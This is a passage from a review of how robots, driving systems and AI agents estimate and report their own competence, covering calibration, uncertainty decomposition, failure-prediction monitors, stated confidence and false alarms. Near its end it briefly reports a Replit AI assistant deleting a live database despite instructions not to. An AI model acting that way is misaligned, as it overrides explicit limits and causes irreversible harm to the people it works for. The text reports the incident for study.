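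In a 2025 study, Conlon and colleagues applied generalized outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. They report that the assessments captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the mission's most important outcomes, and they also analysed how much computing the method required. The study extends the method from delivery puzzles to a system that learned its behaviour and had several goals at once. They also argue that such reports would bring operators' trust into line with the aircraft's ability, but this is not a result of the evaluation.

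### Learning from real attempts

A robot can also estimate its chances of success from its own record. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that answers questions about a task before, during and after it. The robot stores each action as a script that lists its steps, the conditions it needs and its probability of success, which the robot updates after every attempt. A person can ask whether the robot can do a task, how it would do it and how likely it is to succeed. The robot also records each step and why it succeeded or failed, so it can later explain what went wrong.

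The robot estimates its chance of completing an action it has never tried by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps. The example script is a short dance with seven steps. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the estimate is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The robot gives a basic movement with no record a probability of 50%, so a dance of seven such movements would get less than 1%. That figure would reflect the robot's lack of experience more than the difficulty of the dance. Multiplying also assumes that the steps fail independently, which is wrong if a weak battery affects all of them. The researchers demonstrated the dialogues on a small humanoid robot as a proof of concept.

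Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and their co-authors built competence-aware systems that learn from experience, partly through human feedback, when to act alone and when to involve a person. According to Israelsen and colleagues, these systems are meant to improve performance on a single problem, whereas FaMSeC is meant to tell people about an agent's competence over a range of possible tasks.

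A FaMSeC robot reports a score and leaves the decision to the supervisor, while a competence-aware robot decides for itself when it needs help. The competence-aware robot gives her no score to misread, but she may assume too much when it doesn't ask for help. It also learns from her feedback, so if she approves risky actions because she isn't paying attention, it could learn to take them without asking.

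### When the model is wrong

The main objection to scoring a plan by simulation is that the simulation may be wrong. If the planner chose its route using a false model, its self-assessment uses the same false model. Suppose a robot's model gives a 5% chance of getting stuck on gravel, and the true chance is 30%. With a gain of 60 for success, a loss of 100 for failure and a threshold of 0, the simulated score is 0.84, or "very good". The correct score is 0.17, or "fair". Running 100,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the simulated score more precise, but it would still be about 0.84.

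Solver quality would not expose the error either. The trusted planner uses the same model, so both planners may agree on a route that would be excellent if gravel were nearly harmless. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* acknowledges this limitation and studies outcome assessment and solver quality on the assumption that the model is right and that the software has understood the user.

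FaMSeC would address this with a model-validity factor, which would estimate how probable it is that the robot's model produced the events in its logs. On gravel, this could work within ten crossings. The robot would get stuck about three times, but if its model were right, it would get stuck that often only about 1% of the time. FaMSeC would then report a low validity score to warn the supervisor not to rely on the high outcome score.

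Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If the true chance of an accident is 1% per trip and the model's estimate is 0.1%, 100 trips will still include no accident 37% of the time. Even one accident would be weak evidence against the model, since the chance of at least one in 100 trips is about 10% under the model's estimate. A new robot, or an old one on unfamiliar roads, has no relevant logs. Israelsen and colleagues list statistical tests that could be used for this factor and suggest that formal checks of the model might help before the first trip, but they offer no general method.

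Researchers have tested one part of the answer, the surprise trigger, which works within a single mission. However, the test conditions were favourable. The robot's model was a copy of the simulator, including its rules of movement, and lacked only the obstacles that the robot did not yet know about. Once the robot saw them, it could add them to its model and simulate correctly again. The experiment therefore shows that the method can cope with an outdated map. If the rules of movement had been wrong, as on the gravel, the robot would have restarted its simulation from the correct position but still used the wrong odds.

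The robot in that experiment might not have detected the gravel either, because the trigger monitored only the numbers of craters and dust zones in view. Designers could add wheel slip to the list, but only if they anticipated the need. A robot that repeatedly encounters unexpected conditions could also report this to its supervisor, since the pattern suggests that its latest confidence estimate is no more reliable than the previous one.

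A more reliable check has to come from outside the model, by comparing forecasts with real results. Israelsen and colleagues recommend measures such as the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A robot that always forecasts 95% on the gravel and succeeds 70% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.27, while one that forecasts 70% has a score of 0.21. But if the results come from a simulator that shares the robot's mistakes, the overconfident robot will look well calibrated.

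All of these methods also assume that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. In the delivery experiment, the simulator supplied the number of craters in view, but a real robot would have to find them in camera images. If its vision software missed the new craters and the robot had forecast a clear path, the observation would match the forecast and the surprise index would not trigger a reassessment.

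## Benchmark tests of whether learned perception knows when it is wrong

A planner can only estimate its chance of success from the output of its perception system, and in many cars and robots that system is a neural network. The network learns from labelled examples to find vehicles, people and open road in camera images or in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses.

Researchers test whether a network's uncertainty rises when it makes mistakes by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of recordings or simulated routes with known correct answers. This lets them check thousands of estimates against the truth. But no supervisor takes part, so a benchmark measures the quality of the estimates and not whether they would help a supervisor act better.

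### How a network produces an estimate

A network that classifies objects gives each class a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 4 for car, 2 for cyclist and 1 for pedestrian become about 84%, 11% and 4%. Engineers often use the highest percentage as the network's confidence. Doing so takes almost no extra computing, but softmax divides 100% among the classes the network has learned, so the network has to classify a mattress on the road as one of them.

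A similar score can estimate a robot's chance of finishing a task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. The network chooses each part of a movement from a list of options, and the score is the average probability of the chosen options. Zollo and Zemel call this a heuristic because the network learned to predict the next movement, not whether the robot would finish the task. The network could assign high probabilities to the movements that close the gripper while the robot is reaching for the wrong cup.

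An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same job, usually from different random starting points. If the members disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times, each time with a random share of its internal units switched off.

Another approach is to train a separate network to predict failures. Researchers run the main network on labelled recordings, note where it goes wrong, and train the second network to recognise those situations. *LFA* (2026) calls this kind of self-monitoring "introspection" and suggests that a warning could trigger a takeover request or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

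Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers record 50 successful runs of a robot, note the highest uncertainty score in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 46th lowest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top five, a probability of 5/51, or just under 10%. The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs but doesn't limit how many failures the alarm will miss, and it no longer holds if conditions change.

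### Ambiguity and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation, and more training data would not remove it. A distant shape a few pixels wide could be a bin or a child, no matter how many examples of each the network was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's lack of knowledge, and relevant data could reduce it. A network trained without snowy scenes would do better on snowy roads if it were then trained on such scenes.

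The usual way to separate them is based on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. For a choice between two options with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This equals 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the standard formula for an ensemble:

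total uncertainty (entropy of the average prediction) = aleatoric part (average entropy of the members) + epistemic part (disagreement between them).

Suppose an ensemble has to decide whether a shape is a pedestrian or a bin.

| Probability of "pedestrian" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gives 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
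| Every member gives 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in both the top and middle rows, so a display showing only that number would look the same for both. In the top row, every network predicts about 50%, while in the middle row every network predicts close to 0% or 100% and half of them are wrong. In the bottom row, uncertainty is low whether or not the shape is a pedestrian.

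### Which kind a supervisor needs

A designer might want to show a driver only the epistemic part of the system's uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what it has learned. The driver may easily recognise something unlike anything in the training data, such as a sofa on the motorway, but handing her the controls achieves little in fog that neither she nor the camera can see through.

However, the kind of uncertainty is only a rough guide to whether a human can help. A low-resolution camera may be unable to distinguish the bin from the child, which makes the network's uncertainty aleatoric, but a driver with good eyesight may easily tell them apart. Black ice may be missing from the training data, which makes the uncertainty epistemic, but the driver may not see it either. She needs to know whether she would do better than the machine, and neither kind of uncertainty measures that. The distinction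 is more directly useful to developers, who can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data but may need a better sensor to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

No published experiment appears to have shown drivers or robot operators uncertainty caused by an ambiguous situation separately from uncertainty caused by the system's lack of knowledge, and measured whether they stepped in at better moments. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 136 US prescribers matched written cases in which an AI system passed a decision to a clinician. When the case itself was ambiguous, the clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system lacked knowledge of such cases, their preference shifted toward having it make no recommendation. The clinicians saw a difference between the two situations, but they were stating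 preferences about an imagined screen, and the survey did not test whether the distinction improved their prescribing.

There is better evidence for showing people some form of uncertainty information. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) report two online experiments in which people made better decisions with calibrated uncertainty information than with the AI's predictions alone.

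### Problems with the formula

A display that labelled the two kinds of uncertainty separately would also need a reliable way to tell them apart, and recent work casts doubt on the standard formula for doing so. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting noise in human labels. The paper concludes that no exact split is possible.

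Part of the problem is arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues show that in a small ensemble, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty restrict each other when the aleatoric part is low. If five networks are each certain in a two-way choice, the epistemic part is 0 when they agree, 0.72 bits when one dissents and 0.97 bits when two do, and no other values are possible. If four networks give a pedestrian zero probability and the fifth gives 2%, the formula labels about 75% of the total uncertainty as aleatoric, even though only the fifth network is uncertain.

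Christensen and colleagues also trained image classifiers of different sizes, holding back three classes of image as unfamiliar inputs. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the unfamiliar images, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. The aleatoric part often detected the unfamiliar images better than the epistemic part did. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share again. Installing a larger network in a car could therefore lower its measured ignorance without training it on any new kinds of object.

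The formula also behaves oddly under complete ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists the objection that the epistemic part is not largest in that case. If the members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the formula gives an epistemic part of only 0.28 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the ensemble divided between 99% and 1%. The paper also cites work in which epistemic estimators did little better than chance once the data were ambiguous, and it uses a formula based on variance instead. But changing the formula adds to the confusion, since *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the literature now contains many competing definitions of both kinds of uncertainty.

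*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that popular estimators leave out part of a model's epistemic uncertainty. For example, the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they can all confidently make the same mistake. Their disagreement, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, is then zero.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) presents a model that estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by separate mechanisms. Its epistemic estimate tracked errors and its aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguous inputs, so the distinction may be sound even if the usual way of computing it is not.

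### Calibration in changed conditions

Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and success. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share correct in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

Suppose a network makes 50 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 35 are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in each bin, so the calibration error is 10%. The overall averages would hide this error, because average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%.

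Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured a version of this error for two networks that detect objects around a car, one using cameras and the other lidar. They tested both networks on street recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and on the same recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity.

| Calibration error | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
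|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Correction learned on normal data | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Same, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The correction in the second row replaces each raw confidence with one that better fits the success rates in a set of labelled examples. It worked well on normal recordings, but much of the error returned on corrupted ones. The adjustment in the last row also uses how closely each detection resembles the training data, and it helped only slightly. It helped more when the researchers trained and corrected the camera network in Boston and tested it in Singapore. In Singapore, the error was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with the ordinary correction and 3.6% with the adjustment.

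Six-member ensembles and dropout sampling did slightly worse than the uncorrected networks on normal recordings. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest this was because the software had to merge several sets of detections and often combined objects that were close together.

When conditions change, a detector's confidence can become too high for some classes or parts of the image and too low for others. A car entering its first snowstorm, for example, has no labelled images of those conditions. Without labelled examples from the new setting, these errors are hard to correct, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in new settings.

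### Why confident errors become silent failures

Even a perfect calibration score does not account for an object detector's most dangerous mistakes, the objects it misses. Beemelmanns and colleagues' measure covers only the objects that the network reports, because only these have a confidence to check. A network that detected half of all pedestrians and missed the rest could have a calibration error of zero. A missed pedestrian has no confidence score, so nothing prompts the car to slow down or warn anyone. The error is then a silent failure, which the driver has to notice without help.

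A network can also fail silently by mistaking an unfamiliar object for something harmless. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a test of networks that label every pixel of a road image. The networks learned from ordinary street scenes and were tested on real road obstacles absent from their training images. Two standard networks labelled 60% and 69% of the obstacle pixels as drivable ground.

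Filtering out low-confidence pixels did not solve this problem. The researchers had to set the softmax threshold at 100% to reach the 95% detection rate they required, which left no room for adjustment. Softmax confidence was low mainly along the borders between regions, not on the misclassified obstacles. A different design, which scores how similar each pixel is to known classes, labelled 35% of obstacle pixels as drivable but had low confidence where it was wrong. All the networks were trained on only 200 images, so a production system would probably do better, but the result shows that softmax confidence can stay high where a warning is most needed.

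Detectors built to find unusual objects score far better on other benchmarks. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that its method found 95% of anomalous pixels while falsely flagging 7.8% of normal pixels on one set of road images and about 0.06% on another. Even the lower rate would mean some 1,200 falsely flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image, although a designer could ignore small scattered patches. Because these systems look for unusual things in the image, they would not necessarily help when the main network misses an ordinary cyclist.

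### Predicting the failures

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small second network to recognise scans in which a lidar detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. They trained it on the detector's internal activity over several successive scans and left the detector unchanged. About 15% of the test scans contained such a miss.

They scored the result by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The second network reached 0.704. A warning based on the detector's own confidence reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The likely reason is that scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score. (This was a crude use of confidence, since it took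 only the highest score in each scan.)

An AUROC of 0.704 still means many false alarms. To flag 90% of the scans with a miss, the second network also had to flag 64% of the scans without one. In 1,000 scans, it would correctly flag about 137 and wrongly flag about 544. The labelled recordings have two scans per second, so the network would raise more than one alarm per second. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose using it as one source of evidence among several, not as an alarm on its own.

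Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predicted the behaviour of the whole car rather than errors in perception. They trained monitors on the internal activity of three simulated driving systems to warn of a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route within the next two seconds. Their main results used an alarm threshold chosen on the test routes, so their results on new routes, with the threshold fixed in advance, are fairer.

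*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for robots that learn by imitating people. Because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, the alarm is raised only if the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's possible next movements are also scattered. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, and set its thresholds by several methods, some of them conformal. *VLAConf* (2026) also separates unfamiliarity from failure. It first scores how well a situation matches successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn that score into a chance of success.

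| Test | Failures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, lower threshold | 90% | 64% of scans without a miss |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, higher threshold | 50% | 24% of scans without a miss |
| Liang and colleagues, new routes | 50–72% | 3–6% of moments with no failure coming |
| Römer and colleagues, no guarantee | 91% | 35% of successful runs |
| Römer and colleagues, conformal guarantee | 72% | 16% of successful runs |

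The false-alarm rates are not directly comparable, because a robot run can count as only one false alarm, while a minute of driving contains hundreds of moments that can each count as one. For the two robot rows, Römer and colleagues set the nominal limit on false alarms between 1% and 10%, but the version with a guarantee still raised them on 16% of successful runs. The guarantee covers only familiar conditions, and the tests included changed objects and starting positions. The version that caught 91% of failures used a threshold that the guarantee does not cover.

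In the worked example of a lane-centring indicator, the light had to flag more than two-thirds of failures to offset the driver's tendency to relax when it was green. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor can flag 80%, but only if it also flags half of the scans without a miss, and the example left out the effect of false alarms. Liang and colleagues' monitors flagged more than two-thirds of failures in four of six tests on new routes, with few false alarms. Their warnings came on average about a second and a half before the failure. The scoring ignored warnings more than two seconds before a failure, so it may understate the notice a driver would get. A second and a half might be useful to an automatic braking system, but perhaps not to a driver who has looked away.

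It is also unclear how much information about a system's errors can be found only in its internal activity. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) predicted when a driving system's planned path would be off by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that used the system's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal activity brought no clear improvement. The result held for other kinds of failure, including contact with the road edge.

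DARPA considers a confidence signal valuable because it reveals what an observer cannot infer. Advani and colleagues' results suggest that some of the signal may come from facts an attentive driver already has, such as the car's speed and whether it is about to turn. The driver would still not know the planned path unless the car displayed it, and could not weigh these facts as consistently as a trained network. To measure what the signal adds, researchers would have to compare the monitor's warnings with the failures the driver catches without it.

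## Tests of AI agents and assistants that state their confidence

Anyone can ask a language model, a neural network that generates text, how confident it is, whereas engineers have to extract a perception network's uncertainty from its scores or internal activity. An AI agent built on a language model also uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps. If a user asks how likely its work is to be correct, the agent may reply "85%". It generates that figure the same way as the rest of its text, so researchers have to check it against results.

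### Four ways to report confidence

| Method | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | How good a finished answer looks to the model | Plausible mistakes get high figures |
| Agreement across repeated runs | How stable the answer is | The same mistake can recur in every run |
| Forecast before starting | How hard the task looks | Some problems appear only during the work |
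| Stopping to ask | Whether the agent detects a gap that a person could fill | The agent carries on if it misses the gap |

Asking an agent to state its confidence as a percentage takes only one extra question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces, which don't reveal the models' internal probabilities. But these users can also estimate confidence by giving the agent the same task five times and counting how many answers match.

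Estimating confidence by repeating a task and comparing the answers is easy with a quiz question but harder with an agent. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and an agent can't issue the same refund five times, so the user needs a copy of the booking system to test the agent on. Two correct computer programs may also differ in every line, so the user has to decide what counts as the same answer.

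Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to measure what they call outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for a task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can score highly by being consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues did not test whether consistency could serve as a confidence signal, and none of the other 2026 studies described here compares it with stated confidence on the same tasks.

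### How well stated confidence predicts success

Rabanser and colleagues define predictability as whether an agent's expressed confidence reliably indicates its performance. They measure calibration as 1 minus the expected calibration error, and discrimination as the AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence ranks successes above failures. Their overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

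Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second, from τ-bench, has 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

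Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) was the only consistently underconfident model on GAIA. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. These models give a better idea of how often they fail overall, but not of which tasks they will fail. For the airline tasks, the paper's text reports that discrimination has generally improved, but its plot captions describe severe overconfidence and, for most models, confidence that carries no information about correctness.

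The team's public results tracker gives figures for one model, GPT-5.2 (December 2025), on the airline tasks. Princeton's *taubench airline* lists a calibration score of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With a higher reasoning setting, the model's confidence was more informative, and the two scores rose to 0.81 and 0.75, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*. However, its results were less repeatable, with outcome consistency falling from 0.80 to 0.54.

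GPT-5.2's overall predictability scores in the two settings were 0.70 and 0.78. An agent that answered "50%" every time would score 0.75 whatever its success rate, because each answer would be off by 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.25. By this measure, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was worse than a constant "50%" in one setting and only slightly better in the other.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

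Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts made at different stages of 100 programming tasks, using three models from late 2025. For each model, one agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and other agents running the same model estimated the patch's chance of success. The first of these estimators saw only the task and the existing code, the second reviewed the finished patch, and the third looked for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

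| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the forecasting agents had less information. With 100 tasks, the differences between individual pairs of scores are not statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the first agent put the chance of success at 45% because the fix depended on an exact setting name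 that it could not look up. The reviewing agent saw a neat patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

Claude and GPT were also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A supervisor who stepped in when confidence fell would have interrupted successful runs at least as often as failed ones.

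Looking for bugs first reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, although for GPT it lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches about equally. A standard statistical correction of GPT's ordinary reviews cut the calibration error to 1%, compared with 30% when GPT looked for bugs first. But such a correction rescales every forecast by the same rule, so a supervisor can't use it to tell which patches to reject.

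Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Overconfidence also appears on simpler tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python exercises. Every model overestimated its success. More capable Claude models overestimated theirs by less, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

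A supervisor may be able to get some of the information in an agent's stated confidence without asking for it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Among repeated attempts at the same chore, the agents' step-by-step confidence predicted the result with an AUROC of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far predicted it better, with AUROCs of 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. When the researchers compared only attempts that had reached the same step, stated confidence still predicted the result somewhat, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62.

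### What people do with the figures

In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced quiz players worked with 16 AI agents in 24 competitive matches. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%.

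Stated confidence contributed little to that gain. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence scores in 2.2%. Decisions based on a team's own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time, while those based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, although there were few of these.

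The players had good reason to ignore the scores, since different developers had built the agents and the agents' percentages were not comparable. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When the humans and the AIs disagreed, picking an answer by its stated confidence worked little better than chance.

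Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw an explanation that cited specific clues in the question. But players also favoured explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, although sound reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. The study did not vary confidence or explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions.

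When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. This suggests that they learned more from each AI's record than from the confidence percentages it gave.

People also bring prior expectations when they judge a new task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, and it did not display its confidence.

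Participants whose belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as rational, which is debatable because a system's performance on one task can be some evidence about another. Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If a correct answer should have raised a belief from 50% to 60%, a typical participant would have moved to about 55%. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more, and those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. A confidence statement from the AI would therefore have to overcome beliefs left over from earlier tasks, though the experiment did not test such statements.

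A developer could instead warn users about an assistant's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, using a system that classifies skin lesions rather than a language model. Each participant judged 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the result. Some had seen confident or unconfident examples beforehand. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

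Only this warning affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's accuracy, and the effect was small and depended on the measure. The warning had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. The match also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never saw the correct diagnoses and so could not learn which predictions were wrong.

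### Agents that stop to ask

When an agent asks a question before continuing, its user doesn't have to interpret a percentage. In February 2026, Anthropic published usage data for Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex goals, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by Cosmic, a software company. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's captions, which MarketNews reproduced.

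These are a developer's figures about its own product, and they don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. To judge that, researchers would also have to count the times it should have asked but carried on. Many of the questions did not concern its chance of success. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons for asking: offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). A question about which of two designs the user prefers doesn't indicate whether the agent can build either one well.

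According to CFA UK's repost of Anthropic's summary, new users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

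*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success suggests that the agent needed less help; without it, the drop in interventions could equally mean that people were checking less.

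### More time, but harder checks

A driver may have a second or two to respond to a warning, while someone supervising a programming agent can often spend an hour reading its patch, running tests or asking for another review. But the driver can see the car leave its lane, whereas a faulty patch may look correct until someone uses the program in an unusual way.

Suppose a company automatically accepts every patch that a reviewing agent rates at 70% or higher and sends the rest to a human. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, ordinary reviews rated 72% of the failed patches that high, so a human would see only 28% of the failures. With bug-hunting reviews, a human would see 55%. Both figures are below the two-thirds that the lane-centring indicator had to flag in the earlier worked example. That example used invented catch rates for a driver, and a programmer might do better or worse, but the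 danger is similar if people stop checking the patches that pass.

The extra time is also lost if the agent acts before anyone has looked. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not in an agent that acts alone. They also propose testing whether people would better judge how much to trust an agent if they saw its measured reliability instead of its stated confidence.

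## Laboratory and operational studies of false alarms and the cry-wolf effect

A low-confidence reading warns the supervisor that the machine may fail, and like any alert it can be false. Researchers have studied false alarms for decades, mostly with alerts about events outside the machine, such as aircraft on converging paths or a change in a patient's heart rate. Their results should apply to confidence signals if people judge a warning mainly by how often it has been right, which seems plausible but wasn't tested in these studies.

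### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a car is in danger during one minute in 1,000, and an alert sounds in 95% of the dangerous minutes and 5% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, the alert would sound in about 95 dangerous minutes and 4,995 safe ones, so about 98% of the alerts would be false.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous minutes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
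| Safe minutes | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts (about 1.9%) are true. The driver hears a false alert roughly every 20 minutes and a true one about every 17.5 hours. To make half of the alerts true while still catching 95% of the dangers, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 0.1%.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts, because collisions are so rare.

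An alert that is true 1.9% of the time is still informative, because danger is about 19 times more likely than usual when it sounds and about 19 times less likely when it doesn't. Responding is worthwhile on average if a missed danger does at least 53 times as much harm as a needless response. A glance at the road easily meets that condition, but hard braking in dense traffic may not.

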